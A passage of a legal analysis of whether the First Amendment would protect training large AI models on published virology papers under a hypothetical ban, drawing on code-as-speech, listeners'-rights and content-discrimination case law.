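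Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The government controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a string of characters from which nobody can practically recover the input. He thought this distinction absurd, so he showed how to build an encryption system around any of several publicly available hash functions. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

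In August 1997, Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco struck down the Commerce Department's rules, partly because they singled out encryption from other software. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with the result 2–1 in May 1999, but on narrower grounds.

Fletcher's majority opinion relied on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. Software called a compiler translates it into object code, a string of zeros and ones that a computer can carry out. Harold Abelson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the court an example of what source code can express. The definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one, but a few lines of code can state an ancient method exactly: guess the root, divide the number by the guess, average the result with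 the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, which is about 1.414, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to about 1.417.

Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government replied that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. She answered that a computer can't run source code until someone compiles it, and that a little functionality does not remove the protection expression would otherwise have. She added in a footnote that if it did, the Supreme Court would have begun the *O'Brien* case by asking whether the burning draft card had kept O'Brien warm.

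The panel struck down the rules as a prior restraint because officials had unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and the procedure lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires when the government licenses speech. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, expressed no opinion on object code, and did not decide whether the rules were content-based.

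Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who received it wanted to protect their messages, not discuss the code. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to explain ideas, and would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but said he saw the validity of Nelson's view.

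The court record doesn't show that the State Department settled with Bernstein, as Rozenshtein writes, or that the government withdrew the case, as Mark and Scher write. The trial court's order against the Commerce Department was on hold during the appeal, and the government kept it on hold by asking for a rehearing in June 1999, as Froomkin (1999) noted in *Statement on the Bernstein decision*. That September, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing by a larger panel of the court's judges (an en banc court) and withdrew Fletcher's opinion.

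The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department created a licence exception for publicly available encryption source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too strict. In July 2003 Patel, who had repeatedly ruled for him, held that he no longer had standing to sue, according to Brausch's (2016) *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. So no appellate ruling in Bernstein's favour survives, and judges may adopt Fletcher's reasoning if they find it persuasive but don't have to.

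### Junger and the musical score

Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He also worried that the rules might stop him from accepting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version if the chapter contained controlled software.

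The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that encryption code is "inherently functional" and that people overwhelmingly export it to transfer a capability. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming.

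Martin said that a judge should consider what code can do when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. Discussing intermediate scrutiny, he said that national security can outweigh protected speech, but that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. Richey had not required the government to show anything like this in Karn's case.

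The record did not settle whether the export rules met this standard, and the government had relaxed them since the trial judge's decision. Martin therefore sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Unlike Fletcher's opinion, his is still binding in his circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, but it is little help in predicting when a restriction on code will survive.

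### DVDs and printed guns

The Second Circuit did decide whether a restriction on code was constitutional, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. According to Judge Cheryl Krause's account of the ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the court held that programmers engage in speech when they use code to communicate with other programmers, whether it is source code or object code. But the First Amendment never protects a programmer's use of code to give commands to a computer. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, because the law restricted the program for its ability to unlock DVDs and not for anything it conveyed to a reader.

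Krause's own case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The company had already settled a dispute with the federal government (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

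A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026. Writing for the panel, Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider:

- whether the code is source code, object code or something else
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
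- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause rejected Martin's comparison with music. She wrote that nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. She also borrowed an argument from Orin Kerr, the scholar who gave the padlock example, that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but the First Amendment does not protect it.

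She did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had listed many types of file without explaining which ones the law restricted, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. Some of its examples, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the New Jersey law. The trial judge had offered to let the company add the missing facts and it had declined, so the panel affirmed the dismissal.

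Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since another appeals court had accepted that code can be speech. In August, however, the losing side's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to resolve what they called a conflict with the Sixth Circuit. They say that Krause made function a reason to deny coverage, whereas Martin left it for the later question of whether a restriction is justified. This description is fair, though it comes from an interested party. They also report that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted Krause's approach within two weeks. Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court told New Jersey in September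 to respond to the petition. The request does not commit the justices to hearing the case.

### What carries over to a training ban

All these plaintiffs wanted to send code to other people, but the sample statute does not stop anyone from sending anything. The export rules and the sample statute restrict almost opposite activities.

| Activity | Encryption source code under the Commerce Department's rules before 2000 | Papers under the sample statute |
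|---|---|---|
| Selling it abroad in a printed book | Generally free | Free |
| Posting it on an open website | Licence needed | Free |
| Emailing it to a colleague abroad | Licence needed for most countries | Free |
| Processing it on one's own computer in the United States | Free | Forbidden if the purpose is to train a large model |

A developer would point out that the sample statute covers what the export rules exempted. Even when the government treated encryption software as a weapon, it left published science largely alone, partly for constitutional reasons. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit read the State Department's controls on technical data narrowly to avoid a First Amendment problem, and the department later adopted that reading, according to Richey. Judges who favoured the government also relied on what the rules left free. Nelson took the freedom to print code as a sign that the rules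 were not aimed at ideas, and Richey observed that Karn had identified no barrier to spreading information about cryptography in other ways. The sample statute, by contrast, leaves a developer no lawful version of a listed paper to train a large model on.

The government can reply that its statute leaves people freer than the export rules did. Bernstein couldn't put his code on an open website without a licence, but a virologist may post a listed paper anywhere. If the freedom to print code counted in the government's favour in 1996, the freedom to publish in every form should count for more. This argument is convincing against the paper's author but weaker against a developer, who doesn't want to republish the paper and wants to train a model on it, which the statute forbids.

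The exemptions are also weaker authority than they look, because regulators chose to grant most of them and Richey expressly left open whether the government could have controlled Schneier's book. His decision on the disk is also a problem for a developer. Karn argued that the code was already in the public domain, but Richey accepted the State Department's answer that its public-domain rule did not apply to cryptographic software. He let the government control a copy of published text because of what a machine could do with it, which is roughly what the sample statute's defenders want.

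But Karn's disk was dangerous in a different way from a virology paper. A foreign spy could compile the code and hide messages without understanding a line of it, but nobody can compile a virology paper into a virus. If training on the paper makes a model more dangerous, it is because the model can then supply or apply what the paper reports. So a judge would find it harder to believe that the government was indifferent to the paper's content.

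Richey also deferred to the President because the case involved foreign policy. A laboratory in Ohio that trains a vaccine model on its own servers exports nothing, so the government would have to defend the ban without that deference or show another reason for it. But a developer can't rely too heavily on this difference, because, as Fletcher noted, the export rules also restricted Americans' speech at home, including on websites and in conversations with foreigners in the United States. The rules never stopped anyone from writing, running or studying encryption software at home. No judge in these cases had to decide whether the government could forbid those activities, so none recognised a right to process information or approved a limit on it.

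The decisions on function help the government more. Training looks much like the communication with a computer that *Corley* left unprotected, since software processes the papers only to adjust the model's weights. Under Krause's approach, the developer would have to show that training on the papers communicates ideas to somebody. Krause also discussed a Supreme Court case about an illegally recorded phone call, in which the justices distinguished between delivering a recording to someone, which is speech, and using its contents, which may be conduct. The sample statute forbids a use of the papers, so what it forbids may also be conduct.

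A developer could reasonably answer that the Second Circuit in *Corley* was discussing commands that make a machine act, and a journal article isn't a command. In the code cases, judges struggled to decide whether the material was speech. Nobody doubts that a published paper is speech, so the dispute is about whether the First Amendment still applies when a computer processes it. Fletcher's opinion offers the developer some support because she refused to let the government avoid the First Amendment by regulating only what a machine could do with a text, although the text in her case was meant for human readers.

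The answer might be different for the datasets on the government's list. Krause cited an earlier decision that contrasted a book about mushrooms, which is pure thought and expression, with an aeronautical chart, which is more like a compass. A paper that explains how a mutation helps a virus spread resembles the book, but a file of genetic sequences with a measurement beside each one may be closer to the chart. If courts accept that comparison, the statute would be easier to defend for datasets than for papers.

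Even if a developer established that the First Amendment covers training, they would face the functional argument again. Martin would consider function when weighing the government's interest, and the law in *Corley* survived because of it. The functional argument would push a court towards intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny. The government would still have to prove real harm, as Martin required, and the President's judgement alone would not be enough.

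*Bernstein* is most useful against the version of the sample statute that requires a licence. Fletcher objected to the officials' discretion and the lack of safeguards, so her objections have little force against the version that imposes a flat ban.

Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it relied on general claims about the value of its files. A laboratory challenging the sample statute would therefore do better to name the papers it wants to use, explain why its scientists chose them, and describe what it intends to publish from the results.

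## The right to receive information

A developer who fails to show that training is speech can still argue that the sample statute harms people who want information. The Supreme Court has said since the 1940s that the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as writers and speakers. But the listeners who won their cases wanted something a person had written or filmed, or was waiting to say. The Court has never had to decide whether the right to receive information covers a machine's use of a text, or the answers a better-trained machine would have given.

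### How listeners got rights of their own

At first the right to listen depended on somebody else's right to speak. Barthold begins his list of listener cases with Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness who handed out leaflets door to door in a small Ohio town. The Court ruled for her in 1943 and said that free speech also protects the right to receive a leaflet. Two years later it held that Texas had infringed the rights of both a union organiser and refinery workers by requiring him to get a licence before he spoke to them.

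In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), recipients of mail sued on their own behalf. A 1962 federal law made the Post Office hold unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a reply card and destroyed the item unless the card came back within twenty days. Corliss Lamont received a card about a copy of the *Peking Review* and sued instead of returning it. The Post Office took the lawsuit as proof that he wanted such mail and offered to deliver all of it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent. The majority relied on the narrow ground that people should not have to ask officials for their mail, because some, such as schoolteachers without tenure, might be afraid to ask.

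Justice William Brennan went further in a separate opinion. The senders were foreign governments, which might have no First Amendment rights, but he thought the senders' rights didn't matter because the addressees were asserting their own. Without a right to receive publications, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, *Lamont* was the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's. Lawyers for AI companies like the case for that reason, since a chatbot presumably has no First Amendment rights.

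The U.S. Supreme Court took this right furthest in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Agents searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but the Court overturned his conviction because people have a right to receive information and ideas whatever their social worth. Georgia argued that such films might lead to sexual violence. The Court saw little evidence of this, and said that a state could no more ban possession of the films on that ground than ban possession of chemistry books because readers might make homemade spirits.

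In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court said a state may not ban possession of chemistry books on the ground that they may lead people to make homemade liquor. That reasoning strongly favors access to published virology. But the Court tied its ruling to the privacy of the home, and a footnote left open laws against possessing material that could injure the United States, where "compelling reasons" might override the right. The comparison is also weaker because a pandemic would do far more harm than homemade liquor.

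In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the listeners' argument about their First Amendment rights but ruled against them. Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist who called himself a revolutionary Marxist, had accepted an invitation to a conference at Stanford University. Federal law barred advocates of world communism from entering the country unless the Attorney General made an exception, and the Attorney General refused to make one because Mandel had strayed from the stated purposes of an earlier visit. American professors sued for the chance to question Mandel in person. The government replied that they could read his books or telephone him, and he had already addressed a New York meeting by telephone. The justices were unwilling to hold that these alternatives eliminated the professors' interest, since face-to-face debate may have qualities of its own.

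The professors still lost, six to three. The majority said Congress has almost complete power over which foreigners may enter, so judges will not question the government's decision if it gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". The government could not easily claim the same deference for a ban on training models inside the United States. Barthold, who wants a strong right to receive information, says the case helps and hurts his position about equally.

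Consumers won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia forbade pharmacists to advertise prescription drug prices. In Richmond, the price of forty tablets of the same drug ranged from $2.59 to $6.00. Two organisations and a woman who took prescription drugs every day challenged the law, and no pharmacist joined them. The Court held that when there is a willing speaker, the First Amendment protects the recipients of a communication as well as its source. A dissenting justice thought customers could find out the prices for themselves, but the majority said it knew of no general principle that lets the government restrict speech because listeners could get the message another way.

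*Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the last of the major U.S. Supreme Court cases, is often cited for more than it decided. A school board in New York removed nine books from its libraries after describing a list of titles as "anti-American" and "just plain filthy". Five justices agreed only that there should be a trial about the board's motives. Brennan wrote that people need to receive ideas to make meaningful use of their own rights to speak and take part in politics. Barthold credits four justices with recognising the students' right to receive ideas, but Justice Harry Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion, which left three. Blackmun preferred a narrower rule that officials may not deny access to an idea simply because they disapprove of it for partisan or political reasons. An agency that listed papers to prevent a pandemic would not obviously break that rule.

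Even the dissenting justices in *Pico* accepted part of the right. Chief Justice Warren Burger denied that students had a right to particular library books, but agreed that the government may not unreasonably obstruct a willing distributor. An AI developer could claim to be such a distributor, though it would be distributing a model, not the papers.

### Looking for information is different from being told it

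The government's best precedent is *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which a traveller wanted a passport valid for Cuba so that he could inform himself about conditions there. The Supreme Court reasoned that almost any restriction on action can be described as a restriction on information. Keeping the public out of the White House, for example, makes it harder for citizens to learn how the country is run, but nobody has a First Amendment right to walk in. The Court concluded that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. It used the same distinction between action and speech in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), when it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing intelligence operations.

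The sample statute fits this reasoning quite well, because it forbids an action, training, and only indirectly affects what people can learn from chatbots. But the government made a similar argument in *Mandel*, saying it had restricted only a foreigner's movements. The Supreme Court answered that this didn't remove the First Amendment problem, and pointed out that the law in *Lamont* had also dealt, on its face, with the physical entry of mail. Unlike the traveller in *Zemel*, who wanted to see Cuba for himself, the professors in *Mandel* had invited somebody who wanted to talk to them.

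How the government chose what to restrict would also matter. The White House keeps visitors out regardless of what they hope to learn, while the agency lists papers because of what they report. The Court in *Zemel* did not address rules about conduct that apply only to information on one subject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know About the World*, which describes Cold War challenges to controls on passports, visas and mail, treats the question in its title as unresolved.

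*Houchins v. KQED* (1978), the jail case, is less useful to the government. Under its lead opinion, the Constitution gives nobody a right to information that the government controls. In *Saxbe v. Washington Post* (1974), the Supreme Court had similarly held that reporters have no right to interview prisoners of their choice when the general public has no such access. These decisions would defeat a developer's demand for unpublished data from a federal laboratory, but not a developer's claim of a right to train on papers already published in journals, for the reason Judge Bates gave in *Sandvig*.

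### The developer's staff

An AI company's engineers and scientists may still read every listed paper, so they would have to argue that training is another way of receiving the papers' contents. If it is, *Virginia Pharmacy* and *Mandel* help them somewhat, because the Court did not accept in either case that having one way to get information makes another worthless.

A researcher who runs a Japanese paper through a translation program is using software to read it, so a ban on translating listed papers would clearly burden reading. Training on a paper adjusts the model's weights, but no person learns anything from the paper during that process. The model can't hold a right to read because it isn't a person. Training could therefore count as a person receiving information only if the model later brought information to a human being.

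The vaccine laboratory has a better claim than the chatbot company because its scientists cannot compare ten thousand papers and datasets by eye. They use a model trained on the collection as a research instrument, like an astronomer's telescope. But astronomers have no settled constitutional right to a telescope, and *Zemel* suggests that a right to receive information does not guarantee every means of gathering it. The laboratory would probably do better to argue that training is protected research.

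The sample statute has no exception for a scientist who fine-tunes a large open-weight model on listed papers at home, and that scientist's case would be the closest to *Stanley*. Georgia argued that it needed to ban possession of obscene films because it had trouble proving that people meant to distribute them. The Supreme Court refused to let a state restrict private reading to make its other criminal laws easier to enforce. The scientist could make the same argument if the government banned training because the misuse of models was hard to police. But Stanley was charged for possessing films he kept to watch, while the scientist may still read the papers.

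### The authors of the papers

Authors are speakers, and some will want models to learn from their work. The statute doesn't stop them from publishing, but they lose some influence over what chatbots say, and that loss is growing. Barthold cites a July 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under thirty, said they used AI to find information. Fewer people may come across a virologist's findings if no large model has learned them.

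The best precedent for the authors may be *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold uses to defend chatbots. Los Angeles made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops. The Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would protect themselves by stocking fewer books, depriving the public of harmless ones. An author could argue that Congress similarly restricts readers when it restricts developers.

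Unlike a bookseller's customer, though, someone using a trained model normally doesn't receive the work itself. The sample statute also permits uses that resemble bookselling more closely. A user may paste a listed paper into a chatbot and ask what it means, and a developer may let the chatbot search the journals and quote from them. These uses aren't training because they don't change the model's weights. An author whose paper a chatbot can find, quote and explain has lost much less than one whose book shops no longer sell.

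Authors might also object to the list itself. The majority in *Lamont* worried that people would avoid material that officials had condemned, and a young scientist might avoid a topic for fear of ending up on a federal list of dangerous work. That would be a serious harm. But readers in *Lamont* were deterred by having to ask for the propaganda in writing, and nobody has to identify themselves to read a listed paper. An author would need evidence that colleagues had changed their plans.

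### The users of a model that knows less

The ban's widest effect would be on people who use AI systems. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue that AI programs have no constitutional rights, but that their output deserves protection because of people's rights. They think users' rights to listen and speak probably matter more here than the companies' rights.

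Barthold agrees that the strongest argument starts with the listener. He quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to speech, not speakers, and concludes that a text's effect on its reader matters more than its origin. He responds to regulators who call a chatbot a product by arguing that the product's whole function is to produce speech, which the public has a right to receive.

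Atkinson and colleagues reply that if a model's output isn't speech, there is nothing for the user to receive. In their view, listeners have rights because it would be pointless to let people speak and then forbid anyone to hear them. The statement in *Virginia Pharmacy* that free speech "presupposes a willing speaker" supports them. *Lamont* doesn't quite refute them, because although the Chinese government may have had no First Amendment rights, people wrote the *Peking Review* for other people to read, as Barthold acknowledges. His cases show that listeners can win when the speaker has no rights, but not that they can win when there is no speaker.

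The objection is weaker in a dispute over training data than in one over chatbots generally, because people wrote the listed papers. When a chatbot explains what a virologist discovered, the user indirectly receives information from the virologist. But users' claim is weakened because this is also the information they could most easily get in other ways, by reading the paper or asking a chatbot to look it up.

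Training adds the most when it lets a model combine thousands of results to predict something that none of them states, such as how an unstudied mutation will behave. Users would lose these predictions under a ban, since they couldn't find them by searching the journals. But a user who claims a right to receive such a prediction can't point to a willing speaker, because no virologist has made it. The users' claim is therefore weakest for the information they would miss most, unless a court accepts Barthold's view that information deserves protection whatever its source.

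Because no one has trained the better model, the government could also argue that nobody can be deprived of its answers, since people have a right to receive only what is available. *Virginia Pharmacy* makes this hard to accept as a general rule. The customers in that case wanted advertisements that nobody had yet published, and they won partly because both sides agreed that some pharmacies would advertise if the law allowed it. AI users would need similar evidence, perhaps a sworn statement from a developer that it would train a model on the listed papers and offer it to the public. The developer could also raise its users' rights, as Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to do in the Florida chatbot case.

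If users could challenge every law that leaves models less well informed, they could challenge copyright law where it keeps some books out of training data and privacy laws where they keep out medical records. Such laws would deprive users of answers, just as a ban on dangerous experiments deprives scientists of results. The majority in *Mandel* similarly worried that if any American who wanted to meet an excluded foreigner had a valid claim, judges would have to either uphold every claim or weigh each audience's interest against the government's, and the majority was unwilling to do either.

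A court could avoid this by limiting the users' right to laws that pick out information by subject. The sample statute depends on whether a text is about a subject such as viruses, while copyright applies regardless of subject. Users could then challenge the statute, but not every rule that makes chatbots worse. They would still have to persuade the court that their interest is more than a consumer's wish for a better product, since the maker of a banned drug or car could invoke that wish on its customers' behalf too.

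Salib accepts that a law on AI output may burden listeners, but argues that the First Amendment protects listening less than speaking. The older cases give him mixed support. In *Virginia Pharmacy* the Supreme Court protected the customers as fully as the advertisers, and in *Lamont* Justice Brennan would have required the government to show a compelling interest. In *Mandel* the Court declined to weigh the listeners' interest, but its reason was Congress's power over immigration. All three cases involved human speakers, so a judge who recognised the users' claim could follow Salib and apply a milder test without contradicting any of them.

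## Which level of scrutiny a ban on published science would face

If a judge accepts that the First Amendment covers training, the government must justify the sample statute. How strong the justification must be depends largely on whether the judge sees the statute as a rule about virology or a rule about building a dangerous machine. Most precedents on content favour the developer. The government's best reply is that copyright and privacy laws already restrict training, and that courts have upheld such laws without applying strict scrutiny.

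### A list drawn up by subject

The modern rule on content-based laws comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute over church signs. A small church in Gilbert, Arizona, had no building of its own, so every weekend it put up signs giving the time and place of its next service. The town allowed ideological signs of up to twenty square feet and let them stay up indefinitely, but it limited signs directing people to an event to six square feet and required their removal within an hour of the event's end. All nine justices ruled for the church. Nobody had accused the town of disliking the church, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a law that singles out speech by topic gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motives are innocent.

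The statute distinguishes papers by topic, since it applies to a paper on how a mutation helps a virus spread but not to one on how a bridge carries a load. Under *Reed*, the government would therefore gain little by showing that it is not hostile to virologists.

The Supreme Court narrowed *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses advertise on digital signs on their own premises but not elsewhere, and the same rule applied whether a sign promoted a burger bar or a candidate. Billboard companies argued that the rule was content-based because an inspector had to read a sign to know whether it advertised something on the site. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, holding that a rule is not content-based merely because an inspector must read a sign to find out where the advertised thing is.

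The government could cite *Austin* to answer the objection that an agency has to read the papers to compile its list. But the agency would read them to find out what they report, so this answer is weak. The Court also warned in *Austin* that a legislature can't avoid *Reed* by replacing a subject with a "function or purpose" that picks out the same speech. A list of papers "useful for enhancing pathogens" would probably fall under that warning.

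A challenger could even argue that the government had favoured a viewpoint if the agency listed a paper reporting that a mutation helps a virus spread, but not one reporting that the same mutation makes no difference. That argument seems strained, since the agency would not be trying to win a scientific debate. But judges are harsher on laws that favour a viewpoint than on laws that only single out a subject, so careful drafters would list both papers.

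Some commentators go too far by calling almost any limit on AI use content-based. A rule against using AI in an exam, for example, applies whatever the student writes about. Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist writing in The Regulatory Review, bases this view on *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), in which the Supreme Court said the government may not restrict expression because of its message, ideas, subject matter or content. *Mosley* concerned a ban on picketing near schools, with an exemption for labour disputes. The sample statute resembles that ban more closely than most of the laws Straub criticises do.

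A rule on technology can become a rule on content if it depends on the subject of the speech. In 1991 Congress banned nearly all automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the exemption violated the First Amendment, as FIRE's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* notes in its list of related cases. The political consultants who sued gained nothing, because the justices removed the exemption and left the ban in place. Congress could restrict an automated technique but couldn't make the restriction depend on the subject of the call. A court could not repair the sample statute in the same way, because the subject is part of the prohibition itself and removing it would leave no ban.

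### Vermont's ban on using prescription records

*Reed* and *Austin* concerned signs, which are plainly speech. The nearest precedent for a ban on using data is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Drug companies send sales representatives, called detailers, to persuade doctors to prescribe their brand-name drugs. Detailers are more persuasive when they know what a doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies collect this information when they fill prescriptions, and many sold it to data miners, firms that analysed it and leased reports to the drug companies.

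In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies and insurers from selling the records or letting anyone use them for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. The law exempted health care research, patient education, law enforcement and several other uses. In formal findings, the legislature complained that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was "frequently one-sided" because brand-name companies spent so much on marketing, and that these companies' goals often conflicted with the state's. Vermont also funded a programme to teach doctors about cheaper drugs.

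Three data miners and an association of drug manufacturers challenged Vermont's law. The First Circuit had upheld a similar New Hampshire law in 2008 on the ground that it regulated conduct, not speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc*, the court compared the records to beef jerky, a commodity that a state may regulate, and to price-fixing agreements, which use words but which antitrust law forbids. The Second Circuit struck down Vermont's law, saying that the state had put its "thumb on the scales of the marketplace of ideas".

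The Supreme Court agreed with the Second Circuit, six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Vermont's law disfavoured speech based on its content (marketing) and its speakers (drug manufacturers). Academic researchers could obtain the records and use them to argue against brand-name drugs, but detailers could not use them to respond. Kennedy concluded from the legislature's findings that the law targeted a viewpoint.

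Vermont made three arguments for its law, and a government defending the sample statute would probably try versions of at least two. One was that the law regulated commerce and burdened speech only incidentally. Kennedy accepted that laws on conduct may burden speech in this way. A ban on race discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and a ban on outdoor fires can stop someone from burning a flag. But he thought Vermont's law was aimed at speech itself.

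The state also argued that it was merely limiting access to information that pharmacies held only because the law made them collect it. Kennedy replied that the records were in private hands. He cited an earlier decision that the right to speak is at stake when the government restrains "the way in which the information might be used".

Vermont's remaining argument was that selling and using data is conduct, not speech. Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, and that there was "a strong argument" that the records were speech too. He left that question open, reasoning that even if the records were a mere commodity, a law that kept them from one group of speakers was like a law forbidding trade magazines to buy or use ink.

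The Court then rejected Vermont's justifications for the law. Vermont said it was protecting doctors' confidentiality, but the law let pharmacies share the records with anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. The state also wanted to lower costs and improve health by making detailers less persuasive. Kennedy held that a state may not restrict truthful speech because it fears the speech will persuade people.

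Kennedy called his test "heightened" scrutiny but left its strictness unclear, saying Vermont would lose under either strict scrutiny or the milder test for commercial speech. The law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat observed in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012) that the cases Kennedy cited were about strict scrutiny. The chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation objected in an article also titled *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that the Court never explained how "heightened" scrutiny related to the intermediate test that courts normally use for advertising. A developer could therefore cite *Sorrell* to show that it should get at least intermediate scrutiny, but would need *Reed* to get strict scrutiny.

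Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, considered the law an ordinary economic regulation. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)* recounts his warning that the majority had opened a "Pandora's Box" of challenges to everyday rules. He also feared a return to the *Lochner* era of the early twentieth century, when judges struck down laws on working hours and other economic matters. Kennedy answered that the Constitution does not enact a theory of economics but does enact the First Amendment.

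### How far the Vermont case carries over

| Point of comparison | Vermont's law | Sample statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the information | Pharmacies, insurers and data miners | Journals, libraries and anyone who reads them |
| What people may still do with it | Research, patient education, law enforcement and more | Read, teach, quote, republish, or train a small model |
| What is forbidden | Selling it, and disclosing or using it for marketing | Training a large model on it |
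| Whose speech suffers | Detailers talking to doctors | Scientists who would publish a model's results, and arguably chatbot companies |
| Why the government objects | Detailers persuade doctors to prescribe costly drugs | A model might help someone make a worse virus |
| Who can lift the ban | The doctor, by consenting | Nobody in the flat version, the agency in the licence version |

The two cases match closely in the first three rows. In both, the government leaves information available to nearly everyone but forbids one kind of user to put it to one use. The developer has two advantages over the data miners in *Sorrell*. Nobody disputes that a journal article is speech, while the courts had to consider whether a row in a pharmacy database is. The article is also public, whereas Vermont could argue that doctors had not agreed to publish their prescribing habits.

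The comparison is weaker when it comes to the use being banned. Marketing is speech, and Vermont restricted data to make that speech less persuasive. Training adjusts numbers inside a computer, so Kennedy's ink example helps a developer only if the training leads to speech, as a magazine's use of ink does. The vaccine laboratory can show this more easily than the chatbot company can.

The government's reasons differ more. Vermont feared that detailers would change doctors' minds. A government worried about pandemics fears that a model will enable someone to build a pathogen, not that it will persuade anyone that a mutation matters. Kennedy's strongest language is about the fear that speech might persuade, so it doesn't apply here.

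How the government describes the danger could therefore decide whether *Sorrell* applies. If it says that a chatbot trained on listed papers would tell a user how to make a virus spread faster, it is objecting to truthful information reaching a listener, much as Vermont did. It can argue more plausibly that it is regulating a tool if it says that a biological model would design a new viral protein that no paper describes. The sample statute covers both kinds of model, and a judge might well apply *Sorrell* to the chatbot but not to the biological model.

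The government could also argue, as Vermont did as a fallback, for the milder test used for advertising, since most large developers are companies that sell access to their models. The trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta* applied that test to California's required training-data summaries. But commercial speech mainly means speech that proposes a sale, and a virology paper does not propose one. The developer's profit motive does not change this, just as a newspaper does not become an advertisement because its owner hopes to make money.

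### Truthful information that anyone may lawfully have

Kennedy supported his point about using information by citing a line of press cases. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers named a fourteen-year-old accused of shooting a classmate. Reporters had got the name by listening to police radio and asking people at the scene. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to publish such a name without a court's permission. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, holding that a state may not punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance unless the punishment is needed to serve an interest "of the highest order".

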